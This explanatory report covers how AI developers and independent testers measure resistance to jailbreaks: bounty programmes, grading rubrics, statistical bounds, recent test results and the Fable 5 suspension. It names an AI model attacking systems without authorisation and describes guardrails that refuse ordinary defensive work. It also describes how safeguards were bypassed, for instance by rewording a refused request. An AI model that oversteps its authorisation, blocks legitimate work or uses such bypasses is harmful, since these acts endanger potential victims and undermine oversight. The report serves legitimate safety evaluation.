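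Pay affects who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first programme, or about $20 for each hour participants were estimated to have spent. An expert who expected to need 50 hours for a 10% chance of the top prize would earn $30 an hour on average, which is unlikely to attract many people who can earn $200 an hour elsewhere. Later programmes offered up to $25,000 and then $35,000.

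The first programme also paid the full amount for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had no financial reason to seek more detailed ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and moved money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks.

### Deciding what counts as success

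A model can start to comply and then say nothing useful, so testers need a way to judge its answers. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have moved from searching answers for particular words to grading them against rubrics, or lists of what a good answer contains. Anthropic's method has four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question several times.
2. An AI system lists the key details that most of those answers share. This list is the rubric.
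3. An AI grader counts how many of the details appear in a tester's answer.
4. Anthropic compares that count with the unguarded model's average.

If the unguarded model covers ten details on average, an answer that covers five counts as a success for the attacker. That threshold is demanding for the safeguard, since the five missing details may include the one step the attacker cannot work out alone. However, the rubric counts any detail the answer mentions, even if a beginner might be unable to use it.

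Anthropic's testers also learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit each report once. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked, which would take much longer and could be dangerous.

In Anthropic's programmes, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer every question on the list. A technique that worked on seven of eight would not count, even though it might be nearly as useful. Cunningham and colleagues partly address this by also counting "high-risk" jailbreaks, which get the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at the halfway mark.

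### Static tests, automated attackers, experts and bounties

Developers can test safeguards in several ways, and each misses something:

| Type of test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Whether known attacks still work, and whether an update has weakened the safeguard | How the safeguard handles an attack designed to defeat it |
| Automated attacker | How success grows with more attempts and computing power | Whether people would find something the program missed |
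| Expert team | What skilled people can achieve, and how long they need | How often other teams would succeed, since few take part |
| Public bounty | Whether anyone in a large, varied group succeeds | Whether the best attackers took part or tried hard |

Anthropic's best-known figures come from a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic reports that 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% worked with classifiers. The prompts included techniques that Anthropic had left out of the classifiers' training, which makes the result more convincing. But the prompts did not change in response to the defence, and an answer could count as a success if it covered only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answer.

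The figures also depend heavily on which prompts are included. Anthropic had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues instead took a random sample of the human testers' prompts, only about 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and 0.5% succeeded when both classifiers were added. Only 16% succeeded even against a model with no safety training, probably because testers had reworded many questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. The classifiers helped a lot in both tests, but neither test estimates a real attacker's chance of success.

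Static tests are most useful for comparing versions of a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues chose between classifier designs by replaying about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, because repeating the comparison with live testers would have been slow and expensive. They warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests may end up with a system that performs well on those tests but on little else.

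Nasr and colleagues measured how much static tests can overstate a defence's strength. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, but an automated attacker that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on one of the defences and 178 on the other. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure that they didn't just exploit flaws in the scoring.

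Automated attackers can need far more queries than a hosted service would allow. One widely used method sends 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single short attack. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. Their results are strong evidence against claims of near-perfect protection, but little evidence of how much effort a bypass would take.

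Bounty results alone can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because experts may find jailbreaks that bounty participants miss. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers, no jailbreak got answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

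### What the testers achieved

In the first programme, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no single report answered more than five, though the best tester answered six across several reports.

Sharma and colleagues argue that this would greatly limit an attacker with a long project. For example, if a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The paper's own model also gives some credit for partial answers. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which is doubtful. An attacker may also be able to find a missing answer elsewhere.

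In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safeguards. The challenge had eight levels, and each required getting the model to answer a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because its creator had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the technique for other questions. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

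Anthropic points out that participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses they found. This is a fair defence of the whole system, but Anthropic is still conceding that the classifiers alone failed within a week.

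Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of the classifiers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that answered all eight questions at the halfway mark.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
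| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but the jailbreak counts are too small to show that it is the strongest. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. At the cascade's rate, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. Anthropic also changed the prizes and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two versions, so the results for those two are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

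Useless attempts also make the rate look better. The final version received about 114 attempts per hour of testing, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that some testers used scripts. Anthropic left out users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, but this would not exclude someone who kept repeating an ineffective attack.

### What does finding nothing prove?

A test that finds no universal jailbreak can still put a limit on how easy they are to find. Suppose testers find them at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is:

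e^(−*rT*)

The chance of finding no universal jailbreak falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*T*, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one, so 3/*T* is the 95% upper limit on the rate. For 3,000 hours of testing, that limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

At that rate, ten people working 40 hours a week would have a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within two and a half weeks, or 1,000 hours in total. The limit for the final version in 2026 is weaker, at about one per 580 hours, only because testers spent less time on it.

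The public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the first programme's system had been equally easy to break, 3,000 hours of testing would still have found no universal jailbreak 44% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which is wrong for several reasons, most obviously because attackers differ in skill. If only 5% of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the test contained 150 relevant hours, and the upper limit on the rate becomes one jailbreak per 50 hours of expert work.

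Short efforts by many people may also miss jailbreaks that one person would find by working longer. Split among 183 people, 3,000 hours is about 16 hours each on average, although some will have worked much longer. In Anthropic's later tests, the four jailbreaks that got answers to every question from the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

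Testing hours can also overlap. Many testers probably begin with the same published techniques, and the fiftieth person to try one adds almost nothing. A tester with good automated tools may also achieve in one hour what would take many hours without them, as the experts' success against the cascade suggests.

Anthropic's testers had some advantages over real attackers. They knew how the system worked and got feedback on their answers, so they may have achieved more in an hour than a real attacker would. Nobody has measured how far these advantages make up for differences in skill and persistence, so the upper limit is best read as applying to this group of testers under these rules.

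### How a test can mislead

Testers may not be skilled enough to show how strong a safeguard is. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in which players tried to trick AI systems into revealing private data or making wrong decisions. Of the 217 active players, 98% solved the easiest challenge and 34% the hardest. Among the 124 who solved at least ten of the eleven challenges, 73 solved the hardest, compared with one of the other 93. The comparison is slightly circular because the hardest challenge counts towards the ten, and the contest did not involve weapons or serious cybercrime. Still, a company that recruited testers only from the 93 would have concluded that its strongest defence was almost unbreakable.

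The company may also test one system and release another. The prototype that withstood the first programme refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues then used automated attacks to test a more practical version. They acknowledge that the human testers had not targeted this improved system, so its results may not be fully representative. Combining the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing with the later version's low refusal rate would be a mistake.

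A safeguard can fail even when its classifier works, because of faults in the software around it. One report in the first programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault that let the model produce up to 128 more tokens, roughly a long paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it against the classifiers. That makes sense for a study of classifier design, but the fault would have been just as useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that such faults can act as effective jailbreaks and that developers need to test the complete system.

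Graders produce both false positives and false negatives. In the public demonstration, the AI grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic found that correcting the grader's errors would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and regraded the two participants who had got stuck on the last level.

In the first programme, by contrast, the grader often scored answers too highly. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the rubric. Some answers scored points for length, and others used the right vocabulary without explaining how to do anything harmful. Anthropic reached that conclusion by reading the answers itself, and it had an interest in finding them harmless. Independent specialists would be better judges, although developers have good reason to limit who sees such material.

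Jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers create a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured the degradation by applying two jailbreaks to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. An evaluator who checks only whether the model complied would treat both jailbreaks as equally serious. But dismissing the second would be risky, since the gap between them suggests that attackers can find versions that degrade the answers less.

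The organiser's own interests can also affect a test. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants attacked 25 models whose names were hidden. They jailbroke all but two, both Gray Swan prototypes, and a co-founder of the company helped write the article. Hiding the names kept participants from favouring particular models, but Gray Swan still set the rules and chose the requests, so the result would be more convincing if an unconnected group repeated it.

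## What have tests of recent models found?

Skilled testers keep finding ways past the safeguards on even the best-defended models, but this now takes them hours on some models and minutes on others. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Other testers have since examined newer models, and their results seem at first to contradict UK AISI's findings and each other.

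### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures resistance mostly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its clearest comparison is between two models that leading developers released six months apart. A red-teamer needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first model, using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. UK AISI reports this as a 40-fold rise in effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

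The comparison covers one pair of unnamed models in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for a state-backed team or a criminal group. UK AISI cautions that it measured whether the models complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers. But the 40-fold figure may understate the second model's improvement, because the attackers were improving too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies (2025) said that the team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress.

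In spring 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This matters because GPT-5.5 is good at such tasks. In a separate test of its abilities, it completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network that nobody was defending in two of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same job.

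OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up, so the six-hour figure is for the safeguards before those updates.

The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model), reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. It found them in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they did not appear to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

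These are the jailbreaks that OpenAI most wanted to prevent. In the system card, OpenAI reasons about cyberattacks much as Anthropic does about weapons work. It expects a serious attack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and argues that needing a new jailbreak for each would exponentially increase the effort required. That holds if one failure ends the attack. An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of 100 exchanges would complete them all about 0.003% of the time. But if the attacker can retry failed exchanges, 100 successes take only about 111 attempts on average.

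The system card's results for biology are more encouraging. To prepare for more dangerous future models, OpenAI had red-teamers attempt six new tasks based on novel biological threats, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. If the misses were independent, an attacker who needed five such prompts to get through would succeed about once in 860,000 tries. The real rate is probably higher, because a technique that gets one prompt past a filter will often work on the next. The 93.5% comes from OpenAI's own testing, and the company calls it an early result.

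### Known attacks in bulk

Expert attacks are expensive, so few organisations can repeat them on every new model. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI took a cheaper approach and tried many known techniques on seven models from four companies. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* draws on 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of these combinations. It chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

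The targets were 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI narrowed the field in three stages, treating each model and area separately:

1. Try each combination on eight requests and keep it if at least four succeed.
2. Try the survivors on 24 different requests and keep those that succeed on at least half.
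3. Run the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. Any that succeed on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks.

Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the random search found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. For someone who already had FAR.AI's tools, the average cost of finding each one was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (the most capable GPT-5.6 model), or for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

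The failures are easier to interpret than the passes. A company whose model can be jailbroken with recycled public techniques at $58 each has left out defences that its competitors already use. A pass means much less, and FAR.AI states that a pass does not guarantee security. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work, which could still be 300,000 in a set of 100 million.

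FAR.AI's automated grader also missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers judged to be real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every technique, one that always worked would score only about 76%, just above the threshold for counting as universal, so some universal jailbreaks may have failed to qualify. Hundreds did qualify, which suggests that the grader missed fewer answers when a technique worked well. FAR.AI found no sign that grading errors changed the models' ranking.

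In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also used known attacks, but on eight open-weight models. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the types of request that had drawn the fewest unsafe answers in plain form. For violent crimes the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. This is good evidence that a model's refusal of a plain request is a poor guide to how it will respond to a disguised one.

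The exact percentages are much less reliable. In a check against human judgements, the benchmark's automated grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers in the benchmark, but it flagged only about half that share under attack. The answers used for the check must therefore have been harder to grade than most, so the grader's error rate on the rest is unknown. Maple and colleagues accept that the percentages are imprecise and rely more on comparisons between models.

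Three of the larger models tested, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. The three smaller models became less safe under attack, by about 21 percentage points on average. None of the eight results applies to hosted models such as Fable 5, which have separate classifiers around them.

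### An attacker that adapts

An automated attacker can also change its approach after each refusal, as in the study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 mentioned earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a revised version of that study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), added Fable 5.1 and replaced the three judge models with five from different companies. At least four judges had to agree that an answer was harmful. The attacker was an uncensored AI model, and the requests ranged from insults to cybercrime.

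The change of judges matters because one of the original three approved almost everything. The 11.5% success rate given earlier for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 came from that original panel. With the new panel, the rate for the adaptive search is 8.5%.

Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models. In one, the attacker searched for a working prompt, adjusting to the model's replies. In the other, the attacker rewrote each request once, without feedback.

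| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success with one rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks, cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Static attacks succeeded in at most 0.17% of almost 47,000 attempts on each of the two earlier models.

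Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall, but the comparison is not entirely fair because it faced a newer attacker model than the other two did. Franco argues that a stronger attacker cannot explain the whole difference, since it should have improved both kinds of attack by a similar amount. This argument relies partly on the two Fable models being equally vulnerable to adaptive search on the requests they answered, but the study reports 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, which weakens the argument. Still, the success rate of the simplest attack rose about 18-fold, from 0.42% to 7.63%, and a change of attacker seems unlikely to account for all of that. Franco has not rerun the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

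Fable 5 often gave no answer. Among the requests that the models did answer, adaptive search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to engage. That is useful to know about the model's training, but it does little to weaken the safeguard, because an attacker who gets no answer gets no help. Honest users would be worse off if the model failed to answer them as often, but this study did not measure that.

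The study counted 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, but many of them have little to do with catastrophic misuse. Attempts succeeded most often on psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%) and on misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%). The study also did not reproduce all the filters and monitoring in a commercial product, which Franco expects would lower the success rates. The totals may also be too low, because the judges saw only answers that a first automated check had flagged and could not catch harmful answers that it missed.

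### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but Franco collected more than a thousand harmful answers from it. Both results can be right because FAR.AI tested whether one fixed technique would work on at least 75% of the requests in an area, while Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request. The attacker's best success rate on cybersecurity requests was 18.5%, so it had a collection of narrow jailbreaks rather than a universal one.

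GPT-5.6 also passed FAR.AI's test, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in each round of testing before release. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because UK AISI's experts could study how the safeguards responded and build new attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from the model's responses because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Such attacks no longer need an expert at every step. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

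The expert tests are therefore more relevant than the leaderboard for a developer worried about persistent attackers. The leaderboard is better for identifying models that would not stop even an attacker who makes little effort.

Results also depend on what the attacker asks for. In Franco's test, 21.9% of attempts to get help with exploit development succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against either Fable model. A single score averaged over insults, misinformation and exploits would hide this difference. Anthropic gave Fable 5 much stricter cyber safeguards than its earlier models had. The result is consistent with those safeguards working but doesn't prove it, because Franco did not repeat the test with them turned off.

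The definition of success can change a result just as much. The combined success rate against Opus 4.8 would have been 10.39% if a harmful verdict from any one of Franco's five judges had been enough, and 1.37% if all five had needed to agree. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 under the most lenient rules and better under the stricter ones. Fable 5 ranks best under every rule.

### Investment matters more than capability

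Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about five hours and others about 30 minutes. According to a summary published with the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", but the differences are too large to be measurement noise.

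Jailbreak resistance differs between subjects partly because of where developers have put their classifiers. UK AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying customers. Coverage can be patchy even within one subject, and the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Tests suggest that a model's general capability is only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks. UK AISI compared models' resistance in a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The *R*² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, and the contest involved many kinds of harmful request, but the leaderboard results are consistent with this.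 FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in any of the other four areas.

UK AISI and Davies credit the real improvements to the effort companies put into building and testing defences. This is an informed judgement, since neither compares companies' spending with their results. It fits the leaderboard, where the models that withstood everything came from Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI notes that both companies had been refining layered safeguards in their products for about a year or more, Anthropic since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025.

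### The newest models

Independent testing has not kept pace with releases. As of 26 October 2026, UK AISI's blog had no post devoted to jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Its September post on Astra covers attacks the model carried out without authorisation, which is an alignment problem. The institute may still have tested these models for jailbreaks, because its findings sometimes appear in a developer's system card instead, as they did for GPT-5.6.

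OpenAI's reported 91.5% refusal rate for Astra is hard to compare with the independent results because it does not measure how much effort an attacker needs. Results for older models are a poor substitute for testing new ones, since a new version can be weaker than the one it replaces, as Fable 5.1 appears to be against some attacks.

The table brings together the main results. The percentages come from different requests and different graders, so they are comparable only within a row.

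| Model | Tester and source | Domain | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models, released six months apart | UK AISI | Biological misuse | 10 minutes for the first, over seven hours for the second | Universal jailbreak for both |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | Six hours | Universal jailbreak; final fix unverified |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI, reported by Penligent | Cyber | Some jailbreaks took only hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch |
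| Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | FAR.AI, *AI Security Leaderboard* | Weapons, explosives and cyber | 1,500 fixed attacks | No universal jailbreak |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, *AI Security Leaderboard* | Weapons, explosives and cyber | 1,500 fixed attacks | 18 universal jailbreaks by random search, 231 by expert design |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI, *AI Security Leaderboard* | Weapons, explosives and cyber | 1,500 fixed attacks | 63 universal jailbreaks by random search, 385 by expert design |
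| Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | AI4I, Franco | Ten categories of harm | 15,652 automated attempts on each | 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19% of attempts succeeded |
| Eight open-weight models | MLCommons, Maple and colleagues | Eleven categories of harm | Eleven known attacks | Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Cyber | The company's own jailbreak tests | 91.5% of requests refused |

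## How serious is a given jailbreak?

A successful jailbreak may give an attacker anything from nothing new to everything the model could do without safeguards. In June 2026 a dispute over where one finding fell in that range took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for 19 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external red-teamers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

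Researchers at Amazon then tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws, and on new code that they had planted flaws in. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. Her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the most detailed public account of the tests. She writes that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

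After the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic on Friday 12 June from providing either model to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no way to single out foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

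The administration presented the controls as a temporary response to a safety problem. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that he hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue", after which the model could return to general release. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse.

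That reasoning holds only if the bypass gave attackers something they lacked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told them other models could do the same and that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic.

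On 15 June dozens of security experts published a letter calling for the model's return. Moussouris signed it, but she acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that defenders valued the model but weak evidence about what the jailbreak could do.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique.

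Anthropic reports that evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their view seems at odds with the department's order, although a strong system can still have a serious gap. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified Anthropic's 99% figure for the new classifier, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this.

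### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Moussouris argues that the request was "not a guardrail bypass." She says it worked because it was a defensive request, and that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. A Fortune (2026) article about her review nevertheless said she had found that the jailbreak was easy.

The disagreement is partly about what the safeguards were for. Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it, which fits the usual meaning of a jailbreak. But under Anthropic's four categories of cyber use, fixing simple or known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk. The exploit code is the only item in Amazon's report that clearly falls outside those two categories.

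Anthropic responded that the exploit gave attackers no uplift. The company tried the task on eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Flaws that are publicly known, or that researchers have planted for a test, may be easy to find, so the comparison does not show whether the same request would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber capabilities unique to its strongest model, but the comparisons it describes concern the flaws in the report.

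Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying to would make the model worse for defenders. She was half right. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique, but it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. In a later post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave take a middle position. They call the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk subjects. Within a few weeks, people had treated the same report as a national security emergency, a narrow jailbreak, a minor jailbreak, and no jailbreak at all.

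### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors reach a level by adding up four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out.
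- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. It concerns skill at using AI models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

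The total score sets a minimum severity level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous answer, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, suppose the technique that gets a model to find the flaw is public, works on many other flaws and needs only one prompt. In December 2021, capability gain would have been well above 0, and the other three scores would have raised the level further. Today, unless the technique also finds something new, capability gain is 0 and the finding is rated CJS-0.

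The stopping rule makes sense mathematically. Expected harm is roughly the damage from an attack multiplied by its likelihood, and adding scores can stand in for multiplication if each point represents a fixed ratio. For example, if each point meant a threefold increase, scores of 2 and 1 would give 3² × 3¹ = 27 times the harm of two zeros. On such a scale, a score of 0 multiplies the harm by one instead of reducing it to zero. Without the stopping rule, a well-known and easy technique that gave attackers nothing could therefore still reach a high severity level.

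Anthropic's published examples include both ends of the scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. An example of a common website attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity and the last two measure likelihood.

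| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or models do just as well | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
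| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a very large computing budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain is the limiting factor, as in Anthropic's draft. For example, jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic gives an attacker little new capability, because criminals already sell that service. The jailbreak would score higher if the model made the attack better than any service an attacker could buy.

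The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored 0 can still do harm. The score means that the developer should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings. The same caution applies to Log4Shell, since having many tools that can find the flaw does not make an unpatched server any safer.

For the top capability-gain score, Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with what experts can do, while the Forum compares it with the same model without safeguards. On the Forum's scale, a complete jailbreak of an old, weak model qualifies for both a 3, because the model performs as well as it would without safeguards, and a 0, because newer models do better without any jailbreak. The Forum presumably intends the 0 to apply, since it regards a jailbreak with no advantage over other tools as outside the system's purpose.

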